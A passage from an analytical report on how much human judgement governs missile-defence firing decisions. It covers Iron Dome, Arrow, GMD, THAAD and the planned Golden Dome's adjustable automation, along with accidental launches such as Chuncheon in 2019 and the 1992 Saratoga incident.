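where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The radar supplies the speed and angle. Because the speed is squared, a 1% error in measuring it moves the predicted impact point by about 2% of the range, or 400 metres for a rocket that flies 20 km. The prediction is therefore an area, which Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, call the "polygon". More radar measurements make the polygon smaller, but they leave the crew less time to fire.

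The battle management system compares the polygon with a map of protected areas. If a rocket threatens one of them, the system marks it in red and within a few seconds works through more than 800 possible intercepts, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. Each one matches the rocket with a particular interceptor and launcher. The system also accounts for no-fire zones, falling debris and friendly aircraft, then suggests the best option.

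Natan Barak, whose company mPrest wrote the software, gave a similar figure of 820 solutions per threat at a 2012 industry meeting covered by Hayadan, an Israeli science site. He said helicopters were a particular concern because their movement can look like a ballistic missile's. If an interceptor might hit an aircraft, the battery does not fire.

### What counts as open ground

The formula gives a location, but people have to decide beforehand which locations are worth an interceptor. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then head of Israel's air defences, told Ynet for *Trigger fingers* in 2017 that in a war with the Lebanese group Hezbollah, dense urban areas and important assets would get high priority and thinly populated areas would get lower priority. Iron Dome's recommendations not to intercept reflect judgements of this kind.

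Suppose militants fire ten rockets at a region with two protected areas, a town and a power station. Each predicted impact point may be off by 400 metres, and the crew fires two interceptors at every rocket that might hit a protected area.

| Rocket | Predicted impact point | Threat to a protected area? | Interceptors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Town centre | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | Field 3 km north of the town | No | 0 |
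| 3 | Sea | No | 0 |
| 4 | Power station | Yes | 2 |
| 5 | Eastern suburb of the town | Yes | 2 |
| 6 | Field 300 m outside the town | Yes, within the margin of error | 2 |
| 7 | Greenhouses 2 km from the town | No | 0 |
| 8 | Dry riverbed | No | 0 |
| 9 | Short of the border | No | 0 |
| 10 | Field 5 km south of the town | No | 0 |

The crew fires eight interceptors instead of 20. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) puts the price of an interceptor at about $50,000, so firing 12 fewer saves about $600,000.

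If people are working in the greenhouses, rocket 7 could kill them even though the prediction was accurate, because nobody included the greenhouses in a protected area. The decision to intercept rocket 6 depends on the margin. With a margin of 200 metres, the crew would save two more interceptors and accept some risk to the edge of the town.

A shortage of interceptors forces further choices. Suppose four threatening rockets are approaching and only six interceptors remain, each with an independent 90% chance of success. If the crew fired two interceptors at each of two rockets and one at each of the other two, 0.22 rockets would get through on average. If it fired two at each of three rockets and ignored the fourth, the average would be 1.03. Spreading the interceptors is better unless one target matters far more than the rest. Barak confirmed that a battery short of interceptors may let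 targets go or fire one interceptor instead of two.

### What the operator approves

In semi-automatic mode, according to Defense Update, the system prompts the operator for permission to fire and begins firing as soon as the operator gives it. The operator can also choose another suggested plan or override the system and assign a specific launcher.

Officers who have fired Iron Dome say that people make the decision to fire. Lieutenant Dima Kisilov, whose crew intercepted rockets heading for the resort of Eilat in 2017, told Ynet that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". He had 15 seconds at most and used 14, including the time to ask a technician with slightly different data whether he saw the same threat. During the war that began in October 2023, an officer known as Lieutenant O told The Jerusalem Post, in *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, that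 he approved the interceptors on his shift and sometimes had only three to five seconds. In September 2026, a crew on the Golan Heights said in Arutz Sheva's *מהבהוב במסך ועד לחיצת הכפתור* that people identify the object and decide to fire, while the software helps to calculate the plan.

Accounts from the developer's side describe a larger role for the machine. Barak said the system reacts in less than a second, and AlleyWatch, which also quotes him, describes the control centre as the part that "decides which targets to intercept". Richemond-Barak and Feinberg go further, writing that systems such as Iron Dome can identify, track and engage targets "without human interference". They also cite the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, who classes Iron Dome as a "human-supervised" autonomous weapon because people can override it. They report his category as "human in the loop", although "on the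 loop" would fit better.

The claims about speed fit the officers' accounts, since the computer can produce a plan in under a second and then wait for a person. The claim that no person is needed is harder to check. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg do not describe a setting that allows this or cite a manual, and Iron Dome appears to have no public equivalent of the 1987 Patriot manual. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx all have an automatic mode, so Iron Dome may well have one too, but the public evidence shows only that crews normally approve shots.

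A crew may not be able to add much in five seconds. Nobody can recalculate a trajectory in that time, but an operator may recognise a flock of birds or know that a rocket was fired in fighting on the other side of the border. Crews have more time with slower targets. When an enemy drone came to collect intelligence, O had time to ask a superior for permission before firing.

The morning of 7 October 2023 is the hardest recorded test of whether a crew can approve each interception individually. An officer known as Lieutenant N commanded an Iron Dome battery near Gaza for four hours, during which Hamas fired around 3,000 rockets, or one every 4.8 seconds on average. Other batteries handled some of the rockets and many needed no interceptor, so N's crew could have approved its shots one by one. She did not say whether the crew did so, or whether a single approval can cover several rockets.

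### The false launches of March 2018

Late on Sunday 25 March 2018, after a Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza, sirens sounded across southern Israel and Iron Dome launched interceptors, though there were no incoming rockets.

Reports from the time agree on the cause but not on how many interceptors were fired. Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, gives approximately 20, and Ahronheim gives ten. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* relied on residents' videos, which seemed to show at least three salvos. The military does not appear to have published a total. The videos give the lower figures slightly better support, although they may have missed some launches.

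The interceptors destroyed themselves after finding no target, and the explosions at first looked like successful interceptions. The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* reproduces a post that Ahronheim wrote during the alarm, reporting at least ten projectiles from Gaza, most of them intercepted. About 40 minutes after the sirens, the military acknowledged that nobody had launched a rocket.

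Haimovich said his forces had raised the system's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza. The system then misidentified machine-gun fire as rockets heading towards the village of Zikim. Bullets also follow a ballistic arc, so the system could not have ruled them out by the shape of their path alone. In Ynet's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, Haimovich said the object had behaved ballistically and that he "did not care at the time" whether it was a mortar, a rocket or a heavy machine gun.

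He also said there had been no human or technical error. That claim is defensible if the equipment followed its settings and the crew followed orders, but people had chosen those settings. BICOM, a British organisation that reports on Israel, wrote that Haimovich himself would lead the inquiry, so the commander of the forces involved would be judging their conduct.

A person could have refused to fire. Haimovich said "we had five seconds to decide" and defended the battery commander's decision, which implies that the system did not fire by itself. The crew had little basis for refusing in that time, especially under orders to treat anything launched towards Israel as a threat. Knowing about the exercise and the intelligence assessment that Hamas did not want a major escalation might have made them more doubtful. They may have had a better chance to stop after the first salvo, when the interceptors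 had found nothing, but the interval between salvos is not public.

The mistake used up interceptors and, according to BICOM, sent tens of thousands of people to shelters. It also led to an Israeli tank shelling two Hamas positions. Gross suggests that the military may have believed the exercise had been aimed at Israel.

The military announced no specific change. Haimovich said his forces would learn from the event, but he also told reporters that the system "was and is over-sensitive", according to The Jewish Press. Gunfire inside Gaza had already set off a launch in November 2015, after upgrades made the system more sensitive, according to Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The army blamed another false launch on "incorrect identification", in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border*. On 5 September 2026,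 the Israeli military launched an interceptor at what turned out to be its own fire in southern Gaza, Israel National News' *IDF* (2026) reported. These cases are not enough to judge whether false launches have become rarer, because the military does not publish a full count.

### David's Sling and Arrow

Two other, more expensive systems deal with larger weapons. David's Sling is mainly for heavy rockets and cruise missiles, and Arrow 3 intercepts ballistic missiles outside the atmosphere. Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad* puts the price of an interceptor at about $320,000 for David's Sling and $650,000 for Arrow 3, which is 13 times the price of a Tamir.

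Despite those prices, senior leaders control the policy and leave the firing to junior officers. Ohana's *'There are nights we'll never forget'* describes an Arrow control room where a commander and four interception officers work each shift. Political and military leaders decide which missile to use, where to intercept and which areas to protect first, and these instructions can change hourly. One person then decides when to press the button. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Eyal Frankel, said that missiles sometimes land because "we decide not to defend certain areas".

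Time explains the arrangement better than cost does. A missile from Iran or Yemen takes about ten minutes to arrive, but the crew may have only seconds to launch an Arrow 3 at it. In March 2017, Second Lieutenant Chen Shaked, barely 20, fired an Arrow at a missile from Syria without consulting anyone. He told Ynet that the missile could have hit by the time he had asked his superiors. Former prime minister Ehud Barak later criticised the interception as unnecessary, but Shaked had no time to discuss that before firing. By contrast, when Lieutenant Ron Shavit saw a drone approaching from Gaza in 2014, he radioed the commander of the air force for permission before firing a Patriot.

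In March 2026, during Israel's second war with Iran, crews using David's Sling failed to stop ballistic missiles aimed at the southern cities of Dimona and Arad. The missiles caused extensive damage and wounded dozens of people. The air defence force chooses between David's Sling and the higher-altitude Arrow 3 under a policy set by the air force commander, based partly on stockpiles. Officials told Ynet that the choice of David's Sling depended more on available reserves than on price. The air force denied that the failure was systemic, noting that David's Sling had stopped the same type of missile before. Critics replied that even a successful interception at low altitude scatters debris over populated areas. Leaders who conserve Arrow 3 interceptors therefore accept more immediate risk to people on the ground.

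### Mass attack in 2025 and 2026

By the day after the hits on Dimona and Arad, Iran had fired about 440 ballistic missiles in that war. The air force said it had intercepted 92% of them, which leaves about 35 that were not intercepted. The military did not report the size of each barrage or which systems it used. As with Patriot, there appears to be no public record of the operating modes.

Some Iranian warheads made the crews' task harder by releasing dozens of small bombs at a height of 7 to 8 km, turning one track into many. Ran Kochav, a former head of Israel's air defences, said only a small portion of the bombs could be intercepted. Approving each shot separately would be most difficult after such a release, but Israel has not explained how crews handle it.

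An Iron Dome battery commander, Major N., said in Ynet's *Vigilant to threat from Iran* in February 2026 that the system's software had changed since the June 2025 war, and that crews had since practised working with the Arrow and David's Sling teams. She did not say whether the new software changed what a person approves.

A large attack does not necessarily leave fewer people in charge. Ynet reported that Israel had enough warning before Iran's first attack in April 2024 to predict when the first detections would appear, and that the air force commander was in the control room. Frankel recalled dozens of people at the Arrow centre that night. On 7 October 2023, by contrast, the alarms woke N, who took command less than a minute later.

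### Sirens without a person in the chain

Israel's public warning system runs with less human involvement than its crews describe for firing interceptors. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that a radar detection can trigger a warning from Home Front Command, the military's civil defence branch, within seconds and with no person involved. People wrote the rules in advance and have tested them against thousands of real launches. Because the system predicts where a rocket will land, sirens can sound only in the threatened towns. In 2012, the military expected the sirens to give Tel Aviv 90 seconds of warning against a rocket from Gaza, according to The Forward's *Narrow Miss for Tel Aviv as Rocket Nailed in Air*.

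A false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false launch uses up an interceptor and could endanger an aircraft. People can die if a siren is late, so it makes sense to sound one on weaker evidence than a launch would need. But Gross warned in 2018 that false sirens could make people less likely to take the next one seriously. Although the residents of Dimona and Arad had several minutes' warning in 2026, many of the injured had not taken shelter, according to the military, which did not say why.

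Gopalaswamy and Dant present the Israeli warnings as a model for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Writing and rehearsing rules in advance would be useful there too. But Home Front Command can call off a false alarm and let people go home, whereas a crew that fires at the wrong target has at best a few seconds to destroy the interceptor.

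## National defence against long-range missiles, from Safeguard to Golden Dome

Safeguard, built in North Dakota in the 1970s, was the U.S. Army's first working defence against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). An ICBM can fly more than 5,500 km and takes roughly half an hour to arrive. Safeguard was meant to protect American missiles in their silos from a Soviet attack. It had about 100 interceptors, all with nuclear warheads, and the Army ran it for only a few months in 1975 and 1976.

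### Safeguard's single human decision

In Safeguard, people decided whether to release the interceptors. The computer then tracked the incoming warheads, matched an interceptor to each and timed the launches. Patriot later used the same approach in much more crowded airspace.

The speed of the targets determined how much of the work Safeguard's computer had to do. The system's long-range interceptor, Spartan, was meant to explode above the atmosphere, and a short-range one, Sprint, was meant to catch whatever got past it. Waiting to launch Sprint made it easier to tell warheads from decoys, because a light decoy moves just like a heavy warhead in space until air resistance slows the decoy more. But a warhead travelling at 7 km per second covers the last 100 km of its path in about 14 seconds, or slightly longer with air resistance. No crew could have matched dozens of warheads to interceptors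 in that time.

The decision to release the interceptors depended on whether the Soviet Union had started a nuclear war. Radar data were only part of the evidence, and leaders had at least a few minutes to consider it. The interceptors' nuclear warheads were another reason to leave the decision to people, since a mistaken release could have caused nuclear explosions over Canada or the northern United States. After a correct release, the computer's errors would have mattered much less, because airliners do not fly at the edge of space and a wasted interceptor would have been a small loss in a nuclear war.

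Safeguard relied on human judgement for the slow, political decision and automated the fast, mechanical work that followed. The drawback was that almost everything depended on leaders judging the attack correctly, and the crew had very little time to discover a mistake.

### Moscow's A-135

Russia still has nuclear-armed interceptors. Its A-135 system has defended Moscow since the 1990s, with a large radar north-east of the city and short-range interceptors in silos around it. How far the system is automated is not well established.

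According to Russian media, once its crew has switched A-135 to combat mode, the system carries out everything from detection to interception without human involvement. Only Russian media support this claim, but it is plausible because A-135's short-range interceptors have as little time to act as Sprint did. No public document appears to show who may release the nuclear warheads, or whether one permission covers a single interceptor or all of them. Russia has also been modernising the system for years, so even an accurate description of the original version may be out of date.

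### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

The present American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has no nuclear warheads. A three-stage rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, and the vehicle then steers itself into the incoming warhead. The U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019) divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the motor burns, usually for less than 300 seconds. In the midcourse phase, which can last 30 minutes, the warhead coasts through space. In the terminal phase, it re-enters the atmosphere and falls for another one or two minutes. GMD intercepts in midcourse, so its crews have minutes to decide, while an Aegis crew may have seconds.

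Soldiers control GMD from two places. The 100th Missile Defense Brigade has a control centre at Schriever in Colorado, where five crews with five positions each take turns. The 49th Missile Defense Battalion has another at Fort Greely in Alaska, next to most of the interceptors. Its five-person crews have jobs "from managing radars to monitoring interceptors", according to an officer quoted by the National Guard.

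Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Stutz, then the battalion's commander, told Breaking Defense that each crew has a director and a deputy who analyse the situation, make decisions and communicate with the "weapons release authority". He said the Colorado crew deals with the operational and future fight, and the Alaska crew with the tactical one. This presumably means that the Colorado crew considers the whole attack and what may follow, while the Alaska crew manages the engagements under way. Each crew also trains to take over if the other's centre fails.

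The Alaska crew also monitors the ground safety device, which appears to be an interlock that soldiers must release before an interceptor can launch. At Vandenberg in California, where the remaining interceptors are based, a separate detachment monitors and enables the device.

Stutz did not say who holds the release authority. Under the Army's manual, the commander of U.S. Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, has operational control and uses the interceptors as the secretary of defense directs. Release authority therefore most likely belongs to that commander or a deputy he has named. In 2019 the brigade and battalion still belonged to Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces. U.S. Northern Command announced that both units were permanently assigned to it from 1 October 2023.

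The command decides much of an engagement before any missile is launched. The manual has sections on engagement criteria, employment guidelines and rules of engagement, and it makes crews responsible for applying the commander's intent to each threat. The computer then plans ahead and may carry out "certain functions" automatically. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* describes fire control software that merges sensor data into one picture, reports the state of the interceptors and sends them targeting data in flight. This fits semi-automatic mode, and there is no public evidence that GMD has an automatic mode.

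Rules written in advance cover only the cases someone has anticipated. North Korea launched seven ballistic missiles over the weekend of 4 July 2009. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* reports that policy was clear on who could release interceptors against a missile headed for the United States, but not in other cases. The launches prompted much discussion between the secretary of defense and his commanders. Even a crew with the best equipment would have had to wait for someone to decide who could release interceptors in those other cases.

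The number of interceptors assigned to each warhead is not public. Outside analysts often assume up to four, and the military fired two at one target in a 2019 test. The choice matters because the stock is small. CSIS reports that the Missile Defense Agency installed the 44th interceptor in November 2017. If each one has a 55% chance of hitting, close to GMD's record in flight tests, firing two per warhead gives an 80% chance of at least one hit, and the stock covers 22 warheads. Firing four raises the chance to 96%, but the stock then covers only 11. The benefit of extra shots is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since interceptors of the same design can share a fault.

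These numbers suit the system's purpose. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's space policy chief, said at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2026 that the single-layer defence was designed against a small attack from North Korea (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). A crew with half an hour can consider each warhead if there are only a handful, but could not if there were hundreds.

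### THAAD

THAAD intercepts shorter-range ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, just inside or outside the atmosphere. The Army stations batteries overseas and on Guam, where THAAD is part of a defence that the Army is still building.

THAAD must have an automatic mode, since its crews, like Patriot's, can use an "engage hold" to exempt a single track from it. Public sources do not appear to describe how crews choose between modes or how long they have to object. Automatic fire is easier to justify on THAAD than on Patriot, because THAAD does not engage aircraft and mostly intercepts missiles above the altitudes where aircraft fly. The shootdown of Lieutenant White in 2003 is still a reason for caution, because the Patriot system that killed him had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

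### Golden Dome's movable level of control

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield against ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles from any country. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force runs the programme, now called Golden Dome. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he plans a first stage by 2028, built mainly by connecting existing systems, and a second by 2035 that adds newer technology. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully met Trump's order, though the Pentagon had refused to brief the office on the design.

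Northern Command has set up Joint Task Force Gold as the operational arm for Golden Dome's new layers, according to *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (Vergun, 2026). There are no public rules on the task force's engagement authority.

Guetlein gave the clearest public statement on human control at a conference on 14 September 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" as the threat accelerates.

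His earlier remarks emphasised automation more. In April he called for a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). He told senators the same month that he wanted to network the defences, automate them and use artificial intelligence to get "a better fire control solution". That could mean a faster calculation for a person to approve, so it leaves open whether a person would authorise firing. Major General Mark Piper, a deputy operations director at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, went further. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Piper wants to replace isolated systems tied to human-speed decisions with a network that can respond in milliseconds. A person can't approve a response that quickly, though no missile requires a decision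 within milliseconds.

Contractors have promoted the same shift. In an August 2025 report by Defense One (2025), Dan Wald, who directs artificial intelligence at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, described fire control that would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The Army was more cautious and planned to define what human operators do at each of their terminals before adding autonomy, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). This order is sensible because a designer who has not listed an operator's tasks may automate away an undocumented check.

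In August 2026, officials disclosed the first large tests of the command-and-control system, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, said the tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges the military had tried, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). He promised bigger tests over the next year if Congress paid for them. Neither he nor Guetlein said publicly which decisions people made in the tests or how much time they had. A successful test of the data links between radars and launchers would not necessarily show that anyone could have stopped a mistaken shot.

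*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a related Pentagon project, a request for software that would combine sensor data and intelligence into alerts, each with a confidence score. The alerts must work with an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or neither. The Pentagon will accept a five-second delay between data and display but would prefer two seconds. If a single product can support all three arrangements, somebody has to decide separately how much a person reviews.

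In the latest reported decision, the Pentagon dropped SpaceX and two other firms in late 2026 from a contest to write the software that would manage interceptors in orbit, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Unnamed sources said the firms had performed poorly in the first round. This is hard to reconcile with Guetlein's announcement in August that all 12 contractors had passed their first ground tests, unless passing did not guarantee a place in the next round. No public decision since September, including this one, has established who may change the level of automation.

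### Why interceptors in orbit leave less time

The case for putting interceptors in orbit is that they could hit a missile while its motor is still burning. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* explains that the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys by then. One hit could destroy all of its warheads, which GMD would later have to find among the decoys and hit one by one. A burning motor is also bright and easy to detect.

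But the boost phase is short. The table compares an engagement from orbit with one from Alaska, using hypothetical numbers.

| | Interceptor in Alaska, midcourse | Interceptor in orbit, boost phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Launch to last useful intercept** | 1,500 s | 180 s |
| **Detection and tracking** | −300 s | −45 s |
| **Interceptor flight** | −900 s | −100 s |
| **Left for people** | **300 s** | **35 s** |

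A crew with five minutes can consult a second sensor and speak to a senior commander. One well-prepared officer might confirm a single launch in 35 seconds, if already watching and authorized to fire. If five missiles rise together, the officer has seven seconds for each. A missile that burns for 240 seconds would leave 95 seconds for a human decision, but one that burns for 145 would leave none. An enemy could therefore leave no time for a human decision by building faster-burning missiles.

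The designers could try to buy more time for people, but they would pay for it in satellites. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth constantly, so most of them are out of reach of any given launch. If an interceptor averages a speed $v$ and has a flight time $t$, it can reach targets within a distance of about $vt$. An evenly spread constellation then needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{4R_E^2}{(vt)^2}$$

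interceptors to keep one within reach, where $R_E$ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. At an average of 6 km per second, the trade looks like this:

| Time for people | Interceptor flight | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 135 s | 810 km | about 250 |
| 35 s | 100 s | 600 km | about 450 |
| 55 s | 80 s | 480 km | about 700 |

Adding 20 seconds of human review would increase the number of interceptors needed by more than half, while removing the person would reduce it by about 45%. These totals are rough because the formula ignores the interceptor's height above its target and the time it needs to accelerate, but any design faces the same kind of trade-off. Under the assumptions in the middle row, stopping ten missiles launched together from one area would take about 4,500 interceptors. This is consistent with *Golden Dome could require thousands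 of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that building and launching such a network would cost more than $700 billion, so there would be budgetary as well as military pressure to shorten the human review.

The boost phase also withholds the fact that a person would most want to know. Iron Dome can predict where a rocket will land because its motor has stopped, but a missile under thrust has not yet settled its range. On a smooth, airless Earth, a missile whose motor stops at speed $v$ near the ground can travel at most

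$$R_{\max} = 2R_E \arcsin\left(\frac{Q}{2-Q}\right), \qquad Q = \frac{v^2}{gR_E}$$

with the angle in radians. If the motor stops at 6 km per second, the missile can reach about 5,300 km. At 7 km per second, it can reach about 8,900 km. A missile accelerating at five times the force of gravity gains that extra speed in about 20 seconds. Until the last part of the burn, then, the sensors may not be able to tell whether a North Korean missile could reach the American mainland. A test missile or a satellite launcher may look much the same early on. Waiting for a clearer answer would use up the 35 seconds, so a person who must decide early can add mainly context, such as a notice of a planned test.

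The pressure varies across Golden Dome. The first stage will rely mainly on existing weapons, and the Space Force also wants the orbital interceptors to work in midcourse, when there is more time. The system could fire automatically in the boost phase and still wait for a person's approval later in the flight. The orbital interceptors may never be deployed. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and Guetlein has said he would abandon the interceptors if they proved too expensive. By mid-September 2026, the Senate majority leader thought the extra $18 billion requested for Golden Dome was unlikely to pass.

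### Who decides when automation increases

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, and they accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in time. They object that Guetlein described "a slider without deciding who moves it". Nobody has said publicly who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out by itself, or what it should do with a track that might be a launch or debris. They also worry that an adversary could learn what moves the slider and, if several false alarms would push the system into a more automatic setting, might create them on purpose.

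Some failures to stop drones have been attributed to problems other than detection. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Nobody there had the authority to act, and faster sensors would not have changed that. A month later, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American post in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. No one fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

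Golden Dome's first mission, set for 2028, is meant to stop a "decapitation" attack, a surprise strike on the country's leaders, as well as an attack by a rogue state. A surprise attack would come while everyone still believed it was peacetime, when every engagement would need human approval. There might be no period of rising threat in which to switch to a more automated setting, and the leaders with the authority to switch could also be the targets. Golden Dome therefore needs either a peacetime procedure fast enough to work without more automation or a rule that automatically passes that authority to someone outside the target area.

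Gopalaswamy and Dant raise and answer the objection that people can write and rehearse the rules long before they are needed. They note that nuclear command faced similar questions for 70 years and answered them through doctrine and law. US policy on autonomous weapons leaves room for this, since it does not require a person to approve every shot. Rules written in calm conditions, with lawyers and engineers present, could well be better than what an officer improvises in 35 seconds. But they found no contract for the rules that would connect sensors to weapons, or for a model to rehearse them. Gopalaswamy and Dant work in the industry that would sell this work, but the gap they describe would matter regardless of who filled it.

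The reply's weak point is the quality of rehearsal. Israel refined its warning rules on thousands of real attacks, but the United States has no record of ICBM attacks to learn from. It can practise recognising harmless events by studying satellite launches and other countries' missile tests, but it must simulate hostile ones. The rules would therefore have the least evidence behind them in a real attack, when they matter most.

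In Safeguard, the move from human to computer control was a distinct decision to release weapons, made by people authorized to make it. Golden Dome could partly answer the question of authority by treating each increase in automation the same way, with a named officer, a recorded order and a time limit after which the system returns to human approval. The order would need to state what happens to tracks already in the queue. Otherwise, an officer who meant only to prepare for a larger raid could trigger immediate launches, as happened when a Patriot battalion brought its launchers to ready in 2003.

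Golden Dome's command system could spread from homeland defence to American forces overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026). A level of automation chosen for missiles in space would be a poor default for Patriot batteries that share their airspace with friendly aircraft.

### How a nuclear power might read a mistaken launch

A mistaken Patriot launch endangers people near the interceptor. A mistaken launch by a national missile defence could also alarm a country with nuclear weapons. A GMD interceptor rises on a three-stage rocket, and in its first minutes a warning satellite would detect a bright plume much like that of an attacking missile. Missiles from North Korea to the American mainland would fly over or near eastern Russia, so interceptors from Alaska would head in that direction. Russian officers would have to decide whether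 the rocket was aimed at a North Korean warhead, at no real target, or at Russia.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile launched from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before officers concluded that the rocket was no threat. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crew had not received the notice. Russia did not retaliate, but relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good at the time, and the same officers might be less willing to wait during a confrontation.

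Interceptors in orbit would add a different danger, because those used in the boost phase would strike a missile while it is still over or near the country that launched it. If the system mistook a Russian test or a Chinese satellite launch for an attack, it would destroy that country's rocket close to its own territory, and officials there might take this as the start of a war. They might also fear for their warning satellites, since a weapon that can hit an accelerating missile could probably hit a satellite on a predictable path. More automation would increase the danger, because the system could apply one bad rule to many launches before anyone intervened.

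Guetlein's plan protects best against such a mistake in peacetime, when false alarms far outnumber attacks and a person approves each shot. In a crisis, a real attack becomes more likely, which strengthens the case for automation. But a rival's officers are then also expecting an attack and are more likely to misread an American launch, which makes errors in automatic fire more dangerous.

Defenders of the programme argue that a shield makes nuclear war less likely. Berkowitz told senators that it would protect against accidental and unauthorised attacks as well as deliberate ones, and that it would complement US nuclear forces. If a defence could stop one stray missile, a president would have less reason to retaliate in haste. When Senator Angus King asked why deterrence alone would not work against China as it had against the Soviet Union, Berkowitz replied that the United States now faces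 several nuclear rivals. He also said Russia and China object to missile defence because they want to keep the country vulnerable. Even if he is right about their motives, either government could still misread a radar screen. In a November report, the Congressional Research Service asked how Russia and China might respond to the shield, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

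Some precautions would be easy to take. In 1988, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and Golden Dome's rules could block automatic fire at any launch that matches such a notice. A hotline would let an American officer explain that an interceptor had been launched by mistake, but the explanation would have to reach the right people within minutes, and they would have to believe it. Washington could not give advance notice of interceptor launches, because nobody knows before an attack when they will happen.

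## Launches nobody ordered, and the safeguards against them

A missile can launch without anyone deciding to fire it. This differs from a mistaken launch, in which a person or the system selects the wrong target and fires at it. The *Gettysburg* shootdown was a mistaken launch, because the cruiser's captain meant to fire. An unordered launch can start with a stray current in a cable, or with a practice command that someone takes as a real order.

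The two failures need different remedies. Better IFF or a longer review time might prevent a mistaken launch but would not stop a stray current from firing a missile. The operating mode may not matter either, because requiring a person to approve each shot doesn't help if a launch signal can reach the missile by another route.

### A cable at Chuncheon

On 18 March 2019, a Cheongung missile took off during a routine maintenance check near an air force base in Chuncheon, north-east of Seoul, and exploded in mid-air, according to Yonhap News Agency. Nobody was hurt. The Cheongung is a South Korean anti-aircraft missile that can reach targets up to 15 km high. Aju Business Daily notes that people have compared it to Patriot.

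Civilian and military investigators inspected the site, and the air force announced the cause three days later. For this check, mechanics are supposed to replace the missile's operational cable with a test cable and then send a test launch signal from a laptop. Lim (2019) reports in *Miscommunication found to have caused accidental missile launch* that the mechanics had left the operational cable in place, so the signal launched the missile. In a newspaper report quoted by the blog ROK Drop, an air force spokesman blamed unclear communication between the mechanics. The missile cost about $1.3 million.

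Lim's report also mentions the mechanics' negligence. That criticism is fair, but the procedure gave them very little protection from a misunderstanding. They were sending a working launch signal next to a live missile, and whether it launched depended on which of two cables somebody had plugged in. An interlock could have prevented the laptop from sending the signal until it detected the test cable. The air force does not appear to have said publicly whether the equipment had an interlock, but if it did, the interlock failed.

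A Patriot may have had a similar accident in January 1991, at a Turkish base that American aircraft were using for raids on Iraq. A Turkish military spokesman told reporters that the missile's mechanisms had locked and that it had fired by accident during a routine check. It blew up harmlessly in the air, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Scud Missile Fired by Mistake* (1991). The spokesman gave this explanation on the first day, so the cause is much less certain than at Chuncheon.

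### *Saratoga* and *Muavenet*

Just after midnight on 2 October 1992, the American aircraft carrier *Saratoga* fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet* during a NATO exercise in the Aegean. The sailors at the launcher did not realize that the officers in charge were running a drill and thought they were at war. The missiles killed five Turkish sailors, including the captain, and seriously injured 13 others.

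Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, which draws on the Navy's court of inquiry, gives the fullest short account. *Saratoga* and *Muavenet* were on opposing sides of the exercise, about three miles apart. Shortly before the new phase began at midnight, the officer who ran *Saratoga*'s combat direction center decided to simulate a missile attack on three opposing ships, but no one told the missile crew.

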